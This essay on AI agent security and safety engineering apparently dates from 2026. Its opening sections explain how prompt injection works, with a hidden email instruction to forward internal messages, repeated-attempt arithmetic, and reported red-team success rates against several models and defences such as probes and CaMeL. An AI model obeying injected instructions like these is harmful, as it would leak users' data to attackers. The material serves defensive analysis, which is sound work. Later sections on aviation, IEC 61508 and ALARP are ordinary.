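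Reuse also turns a single weakness into a common-cause failure. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

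1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 500 attempts. An attacker can easily send 500 messages with a program.

Even the 99.3% is not a bound, because attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 99.8%, compared with 63% for independent attempts at 1% each.

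Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on tasks where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed at that rate, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some test scenarios evidently resisted everything this attacker tried, though a different attacker might have broken them on the first attempt.

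### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

Most of these attacks use prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed injected text to extract data without any action by the user.

Security engineers have seen a similar problem before. Many websites once built database commands in SQL by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database execute it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the database a command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to store or compare, whatever it contains.

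Language models have no such gap. Nothing inside a model enforces a boundary between the company's instructions and the customer's message, because both are part of the text it continues, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can train a model to give priority to the company's instructions, but it will only usually do so, whereas the database always enforces its rule.

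The NCSC therefore considers it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully eliminated. It compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable".

The NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and above all constraining the agent's actions with ordinary code. Designers should assume that an attacker who gets text into the model can do whatever the model's tools allow. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack will probably cause some. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong component for it.

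### How far do training and detectors go?

Training and detectors make a successful injection less likely. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to resist injected instructions and runs "probes" that check what a tool returns and flag anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The NCSC warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

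Published defences have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues cited by both the NCSC and Anthropic, found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injection. The attacker has the advantage of moving second, and can study what the defender has already published or deployed.

Anthropic's September figures show how much depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade and trained it on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. These are the results for models with extended reasoning switched on:

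| Model | Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, stronger attacker with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

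Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. A company that chose Opus 5 based on the first result would have had the less robust model against the second attacker. The probes are a real benefit against someone with one attempt but help very little against someone with 200. They cut the success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios at least once, compared with 38 without the probes.

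One safeguard created a weakness. In the stronger test, a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers do not usually know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private system, but an attacker can often rent the same model and practise on it unobserved, and then needs few attempts on the real target.

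Other tests give much lower figures. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probability 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. In fifteen attempts, an attacker succeeded with probability 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

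The attacks in this comparison were all developed against other models. Anthropic left out the models that competitors had attacked directly, which do worse because the attacks fit them better. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures probably understate what an attacker could do by concentrating on one of the models compared. The figures also depend on the test. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's earlier result after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, less than half the September figure. Between the two results, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed how it ran the models.

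When Anthropic switched on both its probes and its action classifier, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in a browser-agent test of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which such attacks would succeed. But the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so the limit does not cover attackers who adapt to the new defences.

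In OpenAI's results, indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads, succeed far more often than direct attacks, which the user types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks in October. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Comparing such a rate with Anthropic's figures therefore requires knowing how many attempts it allows.

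### An email task with instructions and data kept apart

Designers can also limit what injected text can do when it affects the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so its designs restrict what an agent can do. The NCSC recommends a simple version of this idea, in which a model that reads someone's text has only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger is allowed to use.

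CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate design with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together. Suppose a user asks an agent to email their accountant, Ana, the amount due on a supplier's latest invoice. Suppose also that an attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

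1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the amount due and sends it to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. A second model reads the email and extracts the amount. This model has no tools. The hidden text may affect what it extracts, but the program contains no step that forwards the inbox, and the planning model never receives the email.
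4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy written in ordinary code checks the recipient, the contents and their labels, and either allows or blocks the message.

This is close to a parameterised query for the whole agent. The plan corresponds to the command, and data from the email can only supply values for its parameters.

The labels matter when the value that fills the gap could itself be dangerous. If the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in a colleague's last email, an attacker who can alter that email can redirect the contract by changing the address, without changing the plan. The interpreter tracks that the address came from the email, and the policy can block the message if the contract's permitted readers do not include that address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that lets the agent send email would not stop this attack.

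CaMeL guarantees that injected text cannot add a step to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it, if the interpreter and the policy are correct. The guarantee does not depend on how persuasive the text is or how often the attacker tries.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with "comparable task performance", but an average over test tasks can hide worse performance on some kinds of work. A request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" cannot work in the same way, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. The policy will also block a colleague's new address, or make the user confirm it, even when the address is genuine. The file-tracking gate in Hossain and colleagues' tests, which works on a similar principle,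 reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by about 4%.

The attacker can still change the invoice from $940 to $9,400, and the agent will send Ana the wrong amount, because the guarantee covers where information goes, not whether it is true. A careless policy can also allow too much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program.

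### Can an agent's security claim name the attacker's budget?

A security claim in cryptography usually states how much work an attacker may do and the highest probability of success with that much work. With a 128-bit secret key, an attacker who can test 2⁸⁰ keys finds the right one with probability 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Adding one bit to the key halves that probability. The claim assumes that nobody knows a better method than guessing, and cryptographers sometimes find one, as they did for SHA-1. Until they do, the claim applies to every attacker who can do that much work, including those who prepare in private.

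Anthropic's 200 attempts per scenario are only part of such a budget, because they leave out the attacker's preparation. Both versions of Shade had 200 attempts, but extra training raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. These figures describe particular attackers, not the best attacker that a given amount of money could produce. Developers also know of no setting that, like key length in cryptography, would multiply the attacker's cost by a predictable factor.

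A company can limit attempts on its own system, for instance by suspending an account after five blocked actions. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 4.9%, far lower than with 500 attempts. But an attacker can open new accounts or use a message that already works on another copy of the model.

A company can't yet make a claim about the model that covers every attacker with a stated budget, but it can sometimes make a claim about the surrounding system that holds whatever the attacker's budget. Suppose the refund agent's code takes the order from the customer's logged-in account and the amount from the payment record, and uses the model only to judge the complaint. Then no message can produce a refund on someone else's order or one larger than the original payment. The attacker can still get an undeserved refund on their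 own order, much as a customer might by lying to a human clerk, so the company should assume that this attack always works and rely on its daily spending limit to cap the loss.

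## How do safety standards set the failure rate a system must meet?

Regulators and standards committees set target failure rates by deciding how often an accident may happen and dividing that frequency among the failures that could cause it. The failures that cause the most harm have to be the rarest. These targets apply mainly to hardware. For software, the committees usually prescribe how carefully engineers must develop it, because testing cannot show that it meets the strictest targets.

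### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The strictest target in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. This target dates from the certification of Concorde, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, so they wanted such hazards to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours.

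Analysing every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a higher figure, four system-related accidents in ten million hours, and describes the target of one in ten million as an attempt to improve on it. Both accounts assume that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions, a round number not based on a count. If it had 1,000, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, which equals the British estimate for accidents from all causes.

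If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in all. A type of failure at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour then has about a 7% chance of happening even once in the fleet. But if there were 100 such types of failure, the fleet could expect seven or eight accidents. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft have remained acceptably safe in service, so experience now supports the 10⁻⁹ limit more than the original arithmetic does.

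Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

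A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no limit.

A calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval. Manufacturers have to assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one.

The FAA also limits a design's reliance on backups that may have failed unnoticed. In one of its examples, a hidden failure occurs four times per million hours and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches four in 1,000. The other failure needed for a catastrophe has a probability of one in four million on a 2.5-hour flight. The combined probability is one in a billion, but the design does not comply because the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed one in 1,000.

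These extra rules are useful because a calculation can include only the failures that engineers have thought of. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand. A thrust reverser, which directs engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, had deployed in flight. An interlock should have prevented this, and engineers knew of no way the interlock could fail. Later tests showed that its rubber seals became brittle with age and shed particles that could stop a valve from closing.

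### How an industrial safety function gets its level

Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate the risk of each hazardous event and compare it with the risk that society tolerates. If the risk is too high, they can add a safety function, such as a valve that shuts off the flow when a tank is nearly full. The safety integrity level (SIL) is the band of reliability that the function has to reach:

| Level | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
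|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means no more than one demand a year. The columns differ because an accident involving a low-demand function requires both a demand and a failure to respond. A shut-off valve, for example, can be broken for months without harming anyone if the tank does not overfill in that time. The automation company Omron explains in *Does the Mode of Operation Affect How the Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* that engineers therefore calculate the permitted probability of failure from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. When a function has to work continuously, a dangerous failure leads directly to the hazard, so the rate of dangerous failures is the accident rate.

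Suppose that a tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, and that the company can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most

(1/5,000) / (1/10) = 0.002

of demands, or one in 500. That falls within SIL 2. If the company adds an independent alarm that lets operators prevent nine overflows out of ten, the valve faces a demand only once a century. It may then fail on one demand in 50, which falls within SIL 1.

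Now suppose a controller must hold back the flow all the time, and any dangerous failure causes an overflow. The same tolerable rate of one in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires SIL 3. The two columns agree at one demand a year, when a SIL 2 valve would let through one accident every 100 to 1,000 years. Engineers often round a year to 10,000 hours, which makes that rate 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

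The calculation can also prevent wasted effort. A "dead man's handle" stops a train if the driver collapses. *An Overview of IEC 61508* estimates that it is needed less than once a year across the whole British rail system. At SIL 4 it would fail less than once in 10,000 years, which is stricter than necessary, so SIL 2 or 3 would be enough.

One weakness of IEC 61508 is that it considers hazardous events one at a time. *An Overview of IEC 61508* gives the example of a jet fuel meant to burn less readily after a crash. According to the FAA, the fuel might have saved lives in 32 accidents between 1960 and 1984, but it needed new pumps and pipes that could have made engines fail in flight. Engineers following the standard could remove the fire hazard and then reduce engine failures only to the level considered tolerable for that hazard, even if the total risk was higher than before. By contrast,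 the Concorde regulators started from a total, although they had to guess how many parts to divide it into.

The number of functions matters for the same reason. If air traffic control has 100 independent subsystems that each fail dangerously once in a billion hours, one of them will fail dangerously about once in ten million hours. A company with 100 AI agents likewise has to divide its tolerable loss among them.

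Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 and has levels from A to D. At level D, the target rate for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT.

### Why software gets a level of rigour

Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often hardware fails at random. Software has only systematic faults, and a new program has no record. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but complex systems have too many possible states to test them all. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a planned, systematic process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation. This process has to be more rigorous when a failure would have more severe consequences.

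DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

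IEC 61508 links software more closely to failure rates. It recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), and an annex describes how existing software might qualify through its service record. The rule of three sets the length of that record, so SIL 4 in continuous operation would require three billion hours without a failure, which is impractical. For new software at the highest levels, assessors must rely mainly on evidence of how engineers developed it.

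### Does careful development deliver the required rate?

*An Overview of IEC 61508* objects that no research has linked a specific development technique to a specific level of software quality, let alone to failure rates that change by factors of ten. It reports that safety-critical software typically has one error per thousand lines, and some of the best has one per 25,000. At those rates, a 100,000-line program would contain between four and 100 errors. The error count alone doesn't determine how often the program would fail dangerously, because that depends on how the program is used (its operational profile).

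A project's report that it used a technique is also poor evidence of how well it did so. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, imagines a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to check that a design meets its requirements. The project could then report using "formal methods", which the standard recommends for the most critical software, even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements or checked a different design from the one used in the product.

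Ladkin would rather require evidence about the program itself. Developers would have to show that their safety requirements are consistent, that the design meets them, that the source code follows the design, and that the compiled program does what the source code specifies. An assessor could then look for the step where an error might have entered.

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council accepted that a better process can produce better software, but found the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. It asked developers to make explicit claims about the properties that matter, state the conditions under which those claims hold, and support the claims with evidence that outsiders can review. Process records would still be useful, for example to show that the installed program is the one the engineers tested.

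Defenders of the aviation approach point to its results. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no passenger aircraft in service had been lost because software developed to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, failed to implement its requirements correctly. If those aircraft flew a billion hours in total, the rule of three would support an upper limit of about three such losses per billion hours for all the software on an aircraft combined. This is a strong record, but it combines many programs and versions, so it cannot be used to bound the failure rate of a new program or version.

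It also excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were wrong. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the thrust reversers and the panels that help the wheels grip the runway until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed a requirement that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed.

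Daniels and Tudor agree that requirements are the main weakness, and want more effort put into improving them. The service record is still good evidence for the aviation industry's practice as a whole, which includes backup systems, trained pilots and accident investigations. A company that copied only the software rules could not expect the same results.

The other answer to the objection is defence in depth: the software does not need such a low failure rate if another system can prevent the accident, just as the tank's valve needed only SIL 1 once there was an independent alarm. EASA, the European aviation regulator, told a meeting that it would not accept careful development as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all the flight controls. EASA never formally issued the draft document behind this position, and Daniels and Tudor argue that the underlying research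 does not support the position. EASA's caution still seems reasonable, because a good record with earlier designs cannot rule out a shared fault in the next one.

### What the standards allow machine learning to do

Engineers develop a conventional program from a specification and can check each step against the previous one. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so much of this sequence is missing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives guidance on adapting functional safety to such components. It sets no binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out.

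The full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical Indian edition. According to TR 5469, established functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. It proposes three classes of AI technology:

| Class | How engineers can show that the risk is low enough |
|---|---|
| I | With existing functional-safety standards |
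| II | With existing standards and additional methods |
| III | No adequate method known in January 2024 |

One product can contain parts from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong in Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs in Class II or III. A small network that detects a hand near a saw blade might reach Class II, because engineers can describe its task fairly precisely and count its mistakes. A language model that decides when to stop the saw would probably fall into Class III, because its learned parameters are too complex to analyse and its possible inputs are much harder to specify.

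TR 5469 also classifies components by whether they make decisions within a safety function, only help engineers develop one, or are outside it. The classification allows any component that could affect a safety function to learn only during development, which would exclude a model that keeps learning in use. Putting a person in charge does not always make a system safe. In one example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

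A successor that sets requirements, the TS 22440 series, was still in draft in 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists Part 1, on requirements, as a project. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives worked examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, the latest stage listed. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, so language models fall within its scope by default. But the new requirements will supplement the existing safety standards, and a model will still need evidence that it meets them.

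ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and requires manufacturers to make a reasoned safety argument. In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for learned components in aircraft. None of these documents offers an established method for showing that a language model meets the failure rate required of a safety function.

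A language model can control equipment if a separate, conventional safety function prevents accidents. TR 5469 applies the existing standards to this arrangement, even for a Class III component, as long as the component cannot affect the safety function. A sandbox is one way to separate the two. An agent behind an action gate is a similar arrangement, but blocking the agent's access to the gate's code is not enough to separate them.

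Suppose a gate misses one forbidden payment in 10,000, and its designers expect the agent to propose ten forbidden payments a year. One would get through about every 1,000 years. If a new version of the model proposes 1,000 a year, one will get through about every ten years, although the gate has not changed. TR 5469 treats such a change in the demand rate as an indirect effect on the safety function, and it offers no adequate method of controlling it for Class III components. To avoid relying on the model's behaviour, a designer can use ordinary code to limit how many payments the agent may propose, then calculate the gate's target as if all of them were forbidden.

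## Who accepts the risk that remains, and by what test?

The organisation that creates a risk usually decides whether to accept it, and in a well-run system a named person signs the decision. That person needs a test of what is acceptable. Several tests are in common use, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same safeguard. Target failure rates for components also depend on these tests.

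### Three regions of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, bases the boundaries on a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
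| Tolerable | From those limits down to 1 in a million | The company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Regulators rarely press for more, though the legal duty remains |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. The upper limits seldom matter in practice. The death rate for construction workers in 1999/2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000. Most decisions therefore fall in the middle region, where the test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

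HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The limit originated with the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Regulators later applied this political judgement to other sites.

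The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. It must therefore buy some safeguards that cost more than the value of their benefits. The disproportion factor is how many times that value it must be willing to pay.

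Many decisions are made without a calculation because regulators first expect a company to follow established good practice. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company cannot use a cost argument to justify a risk in the unacceptable region, or to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

### One safeguard under four tests

The checklist includes an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated rate is one explosion in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years. In 2003 prices, HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800, so the expected benefit of preventing the deaths is

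20 × £1,336,800 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 = £6,684

Preventing the injuries is worth another £2,599, which brings the total to £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely even for such a severe accident, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

Suppose a £60,000 pressure-relief system would eliminate the risk. It costs about 6.5 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company has to buy it under ALARP because the ratio is below 10.

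Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the opposite answer, because the relief system's £60,000 cost exceeds its £9,283 benefit. The argument for using this analysis is that money spent on the relief system cannot be used to prevent deaths elsewhere. The system would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths, at £12 million per death. If another measure could prevent a death for £1.3 million, the same money would save about nine times as many lives. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends using consistent values, and says this should increase the effort spent on some risks and reduce it on others. But a company that saves £60,000 by omitting the relief system does not have to spend that money on safety.

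French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. If similar plants already have relief systems and explode once in a million years, the new plant has to match that rate, even if doing so costs £600,000. It passes without a relief system if similar plants explode once in 50,000 years. The rule avoids putting a price on life, but its standard is only as good as the older system's. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's first common safety targets for railways were similarly meant to stop any member state's safety performance from falling.

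The German test, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), instead limits the risk to each individual, as Global Railway Review explains. Its baseline is the death rate from causes other than disease among children aged 5 to 15, the group with the lowest such rate, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. The European railway standard EN 50126 assumes that a person may be exposed to 20 technical systems and allows each a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Even a neighbour who would certainly die if the plant exploded would face no more than this risk, so the plant passes without the relief system. In this basic form, the test gives the same result whether 20 people live nearby or 2,000.

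All these answers depend on the estimated explosion rate, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions are three times as likely as the engineers think, the ALARP spending limit rises to about £279,000 and the neighbour's risk exceeds the MEM limit.

### Has ALARP become too strict?

In Britain's nuclear industry, this question has become a political dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, forcing risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One of its examples is a target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives a member of the public. Regulators divide the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year by the estimated 5% risk of death per sievert of radiation:

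10⁻⁶ / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

A passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about four times the target dose. In principle the target is only the point at which inspectors stop asking for further reductions, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a level to reach. In one case, a reactor designer added expensive filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

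The Taskforce recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It notes that a Supreme Court judge had already called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the law, in a case that Nail (2025) dates to 2011. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail expects the recommendation to have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry.

The UK government chose a narrower change. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) sets out plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and keep the tolerability framework as it is. An expert panel was to clarify the framework's terms by June 2026. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator expected to publish its revised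 assessment principles in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

In an article in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the government's reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. A few examples cannot show how often ALARP leads to waste, though the filters look like wasted money. Everyday radiation is also a doubtful benchmark, because a company may be able to avoid adding to it at little cost.

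The Taskforce is more persuasive when it argues that companies often add controls they consider unnecessary because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for more proportionate earthquake protection in a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. In March 2026 the Chancellor asked industry leaders and regulators whether the people who manage risk had enough authority to make such judgements, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

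### Who signs, and what reopens the decision?

British law makes the company that runs a plant responsible for the plant's risks, and the regulator's job is to challenge the company's reasoning. American rules for weapons and government computer systems are more specific about who has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability. Before the hazard can expose people or equipment, someone with enough authority has to accept the risk:

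| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive, who oversees purchasing for a whole service such as the Navy |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who is responsible for a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme |

A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree to any serious or high risk, so a programme manager cannot accept such a risk alone to save time.

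Under the Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the US standards institute, a senior "authorizing official" decides whether a federal computer system may operate. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate it. The official receives the security plan, an assessment of how well the controls work, and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The authorisation can include conditions and an expiry date.

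A good record lets someone else reconstruct the decision years later. It describes the hazard, the estimated risk and the evidence for it, and the controls and the tests that verified them. It also names the person who accepted the remaining risk. For ALARP, the company also needs to record the safeguards it rejected and what they would have cost, because its legal defence depends on that information.

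A significant change to the system, a serious incident or a new threat can reopen a NIST authorisation. When an authorizing official leaves, the successor has to review the evidence and sign again. Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that proves worse than expected needs a new acceptance, perhaps from someone more senior.

A decision can also become outdated without any change to the system. HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks because new knowledge or better safeguards may appear. If the chemical plant's relief system had originally cost £150,000, the company could have rejected the cost as grossly disproportionate, but under the same calculation it would have to buy the system if the price later fell to £60,000. Decisions about AI agents need similar triggers for review, since a supplier may replace the model several times a year.

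### Why do error budgets suit some failures and not others?

Many software companies accept risk in advance by setting an error budget, a practice that Google's engineers popularised. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. If a faulty release causes a 30-minute outage, 13.2 minutes are left. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

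The main decision about risk is the choice of reliability target. Managers who choose 99.99% availability allow only 4.3 minutes of downtime a month and will probably have to accept slower releases. This allowed downtime is the error budget, and a team that has used unusually little of it has a reason to release faster. Google deliberately shut down one internal service when it had been more reliable than its target, so that other teams would not come to depend on it never failing.

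An error budget works well when a company can reverse the harm or pay for it. A customer who cannot load a page can usually try again later, and an outage does about as much harm in one month as in another. The budget lets a team learn from small failures before they add up to a large one.

The chemical plant's managers could not learn from an error budget this way. At the estimated rate, the chance of an explosion in any month is about 1 in 1.2 million, so the budget would probably go unused for the plant's whole life. If the managers treated the unused budget as permission to take more risk, they would make an explosion more likely without noticing. Stopping work after the first explosion would be too late, because it would already have killed 20 people.

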